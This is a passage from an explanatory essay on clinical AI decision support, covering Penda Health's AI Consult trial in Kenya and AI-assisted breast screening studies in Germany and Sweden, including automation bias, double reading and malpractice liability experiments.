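The software reduces failures at both clinics, but the AI group has more failures overall because it sees more patients at Clinic B. Individual officers could have a similar effect. The trial recorded only about two failures per officer, so a few officers with unusually high counts could shift the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, so this explanation is an inference from the uneven numbers.

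The adjusted result is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds; before adjustment, the AI group had eight more failures. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

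The trial may also have understated what the software can do. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice. In the earlier study, the error reductions grew after Penda started coaching and ranking its officers. The trial began four days after that study ended, so unless Penda kept the same groups, some officers in the comparison group had just spent weeks using AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would narrow the difference between the groups.

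### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Part of this improvement may come from the software's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record.

Measures of specific decisions did not improve as the notes did. The panel judged that officers gave the right antibiotic treatment, or rightly gave none, to 46% of feverish patients seen without AI and 42% of those seen with it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5% of adults seen without AI and 4.7% of those seen with it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever comparison included fewer than 350 patients.

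A study at two clinics in Nigeria shows that a treatment plan can look better in the notes without being much better for the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers draft a plan for each patient, then revise it if they wished after a language model commented. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who evaluated and treated the same patients without knowing which plans were drafts and which were revisions, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. A reviewer or model with only the notes cannot detect whether the health worker missed something that was never written down.

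Better care may not reduce treatment failures within two weeks, because about 98% of Penda's patients avoided treatment failure without the software. Finding anemia or high blood pressure may also benefit a patient months or years later, after the two weeks have ended. The trial could even count a good decision as a failure if, for example, a patient with a cold who was rightly refused antibiotics came back still coughing. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%).

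### What officers did with red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had issued a red alert. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. It was neutral about the rest. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

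The officers followed at least part of the advice in 77% of red-alert cases, whereas feedback they requested had led to changes in only 38% of the visits that physicians reviewed. Red alerts concern the most serious problems and the on-request feedback covered everything, so this difference doesn't show that interrupting people is more persuasive. No trial has randomly assigned officers to one version or the other. The clearer advantage of automatic checking is that it also reaches officers who see no reason to ask.

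The low rate of full compliance shows that officers did not simply obey the software, and their use of part of its advice resembles the negotiating that Sivaraman and colleagues saw among sepsis clinicians. But the panel considered the officers' response to the advice justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if it had objected to every case of full compliance, at least 521 of the 805 decisions to depart from the advice would still have been unjustified. Departing from the advice does not necessarily take much judgment, since an officer can do so by closing a correct alert without reading it.

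Early in the 2025 rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had generated several red alerts to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the officer had seen them.

The panel's figures may still exaggerate the missed benefit. Its members judged the officers' decisions from the same record the software used, while the officers could see the patients. Some decisions that looked unjustified on paper may therefore have had a good reason that the officer did not record. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others said the software recommended drugs or tests that were unavailable.

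Pushing officers to resolve every red alert would therefore be a mistake. By the end of the 2025 study, the most compliant tenth of officers left no visits in red. If about 4% of red alerts contain unsafe advice, as in the trial, an officer who resolves them all will sometimes harm a patient, unless they can clear an alert by explaining their decision in the notes. Penda could instead ask officers for a short reason whenever they override a red alert and have a physician review a sample. Officers could then get feedback on whether their decisions, including overrides, were sound, rather than on how often the screen turned green.

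## Two readers and one AI: breast screening in Germany

The clinical officers at Penda worked alone, so AI Consult could influence only one clinician's judgment of each patient. Many European breast-screening programs use double reading, in which two clinicians examine the same images without knowing each other's results. If both use the same AI, each may become more accurate, but they may also become more likely to make the same mistake.

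### Why programs use two readers

Radiologists in a screening program read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, and nearly all are normal. In Germany, screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. Small tumors are easy to overlook, and a second reader may find those the first missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured this benefit in 99,013 Dutch screenings. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found 82 more, which raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second readers recalled another 612 women for further tests, most of whom did not have cancer.

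A second reading adds less if the first reader's decision influences it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women at English centers, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing that decision made almost no difference to how often the second disagreed. Second readers were apparently influenced more by decisions to recall, though the centers also differed in other ways.

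The English centers found about as many cancers whether or not the second reader worked blind. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study with a clearer difference, in which double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when they did not. Unlike the English centers, the Dutch program had no third opinion to settle disagreements.

De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. Pairs who agreed more did not find noticeably fewer cancers, but the study did not count cancers that appeared between screenings. An AI with a reputation for accuracy might influence readers as much as a senior colleague does, but it would be reading alongside all of them.

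### A label before reading and an alert after

Germany's program invites women aged 50 to 69 and takes two images of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. The program detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

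*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the introduction of AI at 12 German screening sites. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The software was Vara MG, a commercial product, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes it.

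Vara scores every examination for signs of cancer. It labels the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, as normal, and the radiologist can see this label in the worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software has what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist first reads the images without help. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls them clear. It marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can then keep or change the decision. The remaining examinations get neither a label nor an alert, because the software cannot classify them with enough confidence.

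The normal label therefore works as AI-first advice, while the safety net is clinician-first and appears only when the radiologist may have missed a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias where it would cause false alarms. They also suggest that the normal label may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. The same influence could discourage them from recalling a woman whose cancer the software has missed.

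Each radiologist decided separately whether to use Vara, and those who read without it could not see a colleague's AI results. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the software. For 152,970 of them (59%), only one reader did. Most women in the AI group therefore still had one reader who judged their images without the software's help, unless that reader had noticed the label in the worklist.

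### One more cancer per thousand women

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would eventually have become invasive, but others would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Screening found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used and 4.8 when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

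The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts after they had called an examination clear, and they accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study, so the radiologists were not simply recalling women because an alert had appeared. Alerts were far rarer than at Penda, at about 9 for every 1,000 women.

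Without the alerts, the program would probably have missed many of these 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that it would have missed all of them, but an alert means only that one radiologist had called the images clear, and the other may already have flagged some of the same women. It is also unclear how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. The researchers left that question to follow-up after two or three years, when missed cancers would have had time to appear.

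### How radiologists sorted the patients

In PRAIM, radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and their usual one for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to AI. Some radiologists chose after seeing the label, reading the images labeled normal in Vara and switching to their usual viewer for the rest. They did this because annotations from different viewers did not display well together at consensus conferences, and because for part of the study Vara could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, suspicious images were overrepresented in the control group, where 53.3% of examinations were labeled normal, compared with 59.4% in the AI group.

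The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had labeled it normal. They then weighted the examinations:

weight in the AI group = 1 − probability of being in the AI group

weight in the control group = probability of being in the AI group

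Suppose a pair of radiologists uses Vara for 90 of 100 examinations labeled normal. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 9. If a pair uses Vara for half of the 100, each set has a total weight of 25. The final comparison therefore mostly reflects radiologists who regularly worked both with and without Vara.

The weighting adjustment changed the results considerably. Without it, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a much smaller gap than after adjustment. The unadjusted recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

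There are good reasons to trust the adjusted figures more, but the adjustment can't remove every source of bias. The weighting only separates normal images from all others. If radiologists were especially likely to switch viewers for the most worrying images, the control group would still contain too many cancers, and the study would understate the benefit of AI. In a test using a placebo in place of the AI, the method gave a difference of 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

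### Whether the normal label makes radiologists less careful

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labeled normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones, and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. As with the green photographs in Aalborg, the label may not explain the whole difference, since normal images are quicker to read anyway. The researchers could measure reading times only in Vara's viewer, so they had no times for similar images without a visible label.

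A more direct test would be whether radiologists in the AI group found fewer of the cancers that the software had labeled normal. In that group, 20 of 154,891 examinations labeled normal led to a cancer diagnosis, or 13 per 100,000. The software also scored the control group's images, where the figure was 25 of 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such diagnoses instead of 20.

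This gap is consistent with the label making radiologists less vigilant, but it has other possible explanations. The figures are unadjusted, and radiologists contributed different numbers of examinations to each group. A radiologist who opened an image labeled normal and saw something suspicious might also have switched to the old viewer before submitting the report, which would move any cancer found to the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty.

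The comparison could also hide an effect, because two things would make the groups more alike. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the label in the worklist before they switched viewers, and most women in the AI group had one reader who did not use Vara.

Radiologists in the AI group did not seem reluctant to question the label, either. They recalled 1.2% of the women whose images the AI labeled normal, compared with 1.1% in the control group. Less careful reading would probably have led to fewer recalls, though these figures are also unadjusted. A screening program could settle the question by hiding the label on a random sample of examinations, then counting the cancers found at screening and those that appeared later.

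Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations labeled normal. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would be 15% lower, and radiologists would read 56.7% fewer examinations. But the calculation can subtract only the cancers that radiologists found in those examinations, so it leaves out any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

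### When two readers share one AI

If both radiologists rely on the software, a screening program could miss more cancers even if each radiologist becomes more accurate. In an invented example, 1,000 women all have breast cancer. Without AI, each of two readers misses 20% of the cancers, and their misses are unrelated. Both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), or 40 cancers, and both find 64%, so they agree on 68%.

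Now both readers see the output of an AI that misses 100 of the 1,000 cancers. Each reader misses 60% of those 100, because the AI's output reassures them, but only 10% of the other 900. Each reader therefore misses 60 + 90 = 150 cancers, or 15%, which is an improvement. But both readers miss the same 36 of the 100 cancers the AI missed (0.6 × 0.6 × 100) and the same 9 of the other 900 (0.1 × 0.1 × 900), so the program now misses 45 cancers instead of 40.

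| | Missed by each reader | Readers agree | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reader uses AI | 20% | 68% | 4% |
| Both use it | 15% | 79% | 4.5% |
| Only one uses it | 15% and 20% | 71% | 3% |

A hospital that tracked readers' individual accuracy and agreement would see both improve when it gave the AI to everyone, even though its screening program was missing more cancers. In this example, the hospital would do best to give the AI to only one reader in each pair.

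The result depends on the assumptions. In the example, the program finds every cancer that either reader flags, so the consensus conference never dismisses a real one. The readers' misses are unrelated once the AI's output is taken into account, and the example leaves out false alarms. If each reader missed 50% of the cancers that the AI missed, instead of 60%, both would miss 34 of the 1,000, fewer than without AI. The break-even point is about 56%. A better AI would also reverse the result. If it missed 50 cancers instead of 100, and the readers responded to it as before, both would miss about 28.

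The least realistic assumption is that readers without AI make unrelated mistakes, because a tumor hidden in dense tissue is hard for everybody to see. Suppose instead that the 100 cancers the AI misses are also difficult for people, and that each reader without AI would miss 60 of them and 140 of the other 900, for a total of 200. Without AI, both readers would then miss the same 58 or so cancers. That number would fall to 50 if one reader used the AI and 45 if both did, so giving it to both would now be the best choice.

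A program therefore has to measure how often its two readers miss the same cancer, with and without the AI. PRAIM included pairs in which neither, one or both readers used the software, but the radiologists chose whether to use it. A trial could instead randomly assign which readers use it.

### Fewer readers in Sweden

The strongest evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The control group had ordinary double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that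 roughly nine in ten women in the AI group had only one reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 82 cases compared with 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did so, but it did not establish a decrease.

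Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the program correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

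The MASAI results are still reassuring about the danger in the invented example. Only one radiologist read most women's mammograms, and the radiologists saw the AI's marks, yet interval cancers did not noticeably increase. The AI's accuracy apparently made up for any loss of independence. But the trial had no group in which two radiologists worked independently of an AI that gave a separate opinion, so it can't show whether more independence would have caught still more cancers.

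### Double reading with the AI's answer on the screen

A smaller study found an effect in the opposite direction. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, recreated double reading and consensus with three radiologists and the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists first read the images without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's scores and marks on the screen.

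With AI, the share of cancers the radiologists caught fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had previously found. Having two readers and a consensus discussion did not prevent this drop in detection, because all the radiologists involved had seen the same AI output.

The AI led radiologists to drop suspicions far more often than to raise them. After looking at its output, first readers changed 66 examinations from suspicious to clear and only 2 from clear to suspicious. Second readers changed 102 and 4, respectively. Of the 168 changes to clear, 57 were wrong. The radiologists most readily dropped suspicions based on faint signs, and seldom changed their minds about findings they had rated as probably or definitely malignant. English second readers had shown the opposite tendency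 with human colleagues, following a colleague's suspicions but not a colleague's reassurance.

The high proportion of cancers limits what the study can show about ordinary screening. Without AI, the radiologists had become so suspicious that they recalled a third of the healthy women, too many for any screening program. The AI's threshold came from normal screening, and using it brought their recall rate closer to normal. Even with AI, they caught more of these cancers than the original screening had (75% compared with 61%). The study shows that an AI can shift both readers in the same direction at once, but it doesn't show that the shift would be harmful in a real program.

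Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also expect radiologists to become less sensitive when they know they are reading a low-risk list. Vara offers such a list in a tab that shows only examinations labeled normal, one after another.

Radiologists do not always defer to an AI, though. In the experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the first reader's marks, which came from either an AI or a colleague. After first readings of equal quality, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high with the AI as with a colleague, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether an AI or a person had made the marks, and 13.6% when they did not. But their skepticism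 toward the AI also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI findings of cancer, while they dismissed no correct findings by a colleague.

An AI can also serve as a separate reader alongside the radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues cite a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Separate reading keeps the initial opinions independent, but someone still has to decide between them when they conflict.

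### The legal cost of disagreeing

A radiologist who rejects an alert leaves a record of having been warned. If the woman later turns out to have cancer, her lawyer can point out that the software marked the tumor and the radiologist overruled it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by Axios in November, Bettelheim (2026) described experiments that test how jurors might react.

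Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main experiment, led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed cancer in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

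A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued is therefore safer agreeing with the AI than disagreeing with it, at least when the AI reports a disease. Bernstein warns that this could lead to defensive medicine, with doctors ordering scans they consider unnecessary. If PRAIM's radiologists had accepted all 1,156 alerts they rejected, and the consensus conferences had recalled the same proportion as for the accepted alerts, the program would have recalled about 580 more women, or 2.2 per 1,000. Some of them would have had cancer, but nobody yet knew how many. The alert would also have become a less useful second opinion, because a radiologist's agreement would no longer mean they had found the alert convincing.

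When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bettelheim reports that telling jurors the error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

The order of reading also mattered. In a follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without AI and then again with AI. The safety net also comes after the radiologist's own reading, so radiologists who use it may have some of this legal protection. Hospitals may therefore have a legal reason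 to prefer clinician-first workflows even where the evidence on accuracy is mixed.

These participants judged short written stories without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. The results are also less relevant to Germany, where judges decide malpractice cases without a jury. Experts told Bettelheim there were few legal precedents even in the United States.

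The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could relieve some of the pressure to accept every alert, but only if they also covered doctors who overruled the AI in good faith. If they protected only doctors who followed bad advice, overruling the AI would become an even greater legal risk by comparison.
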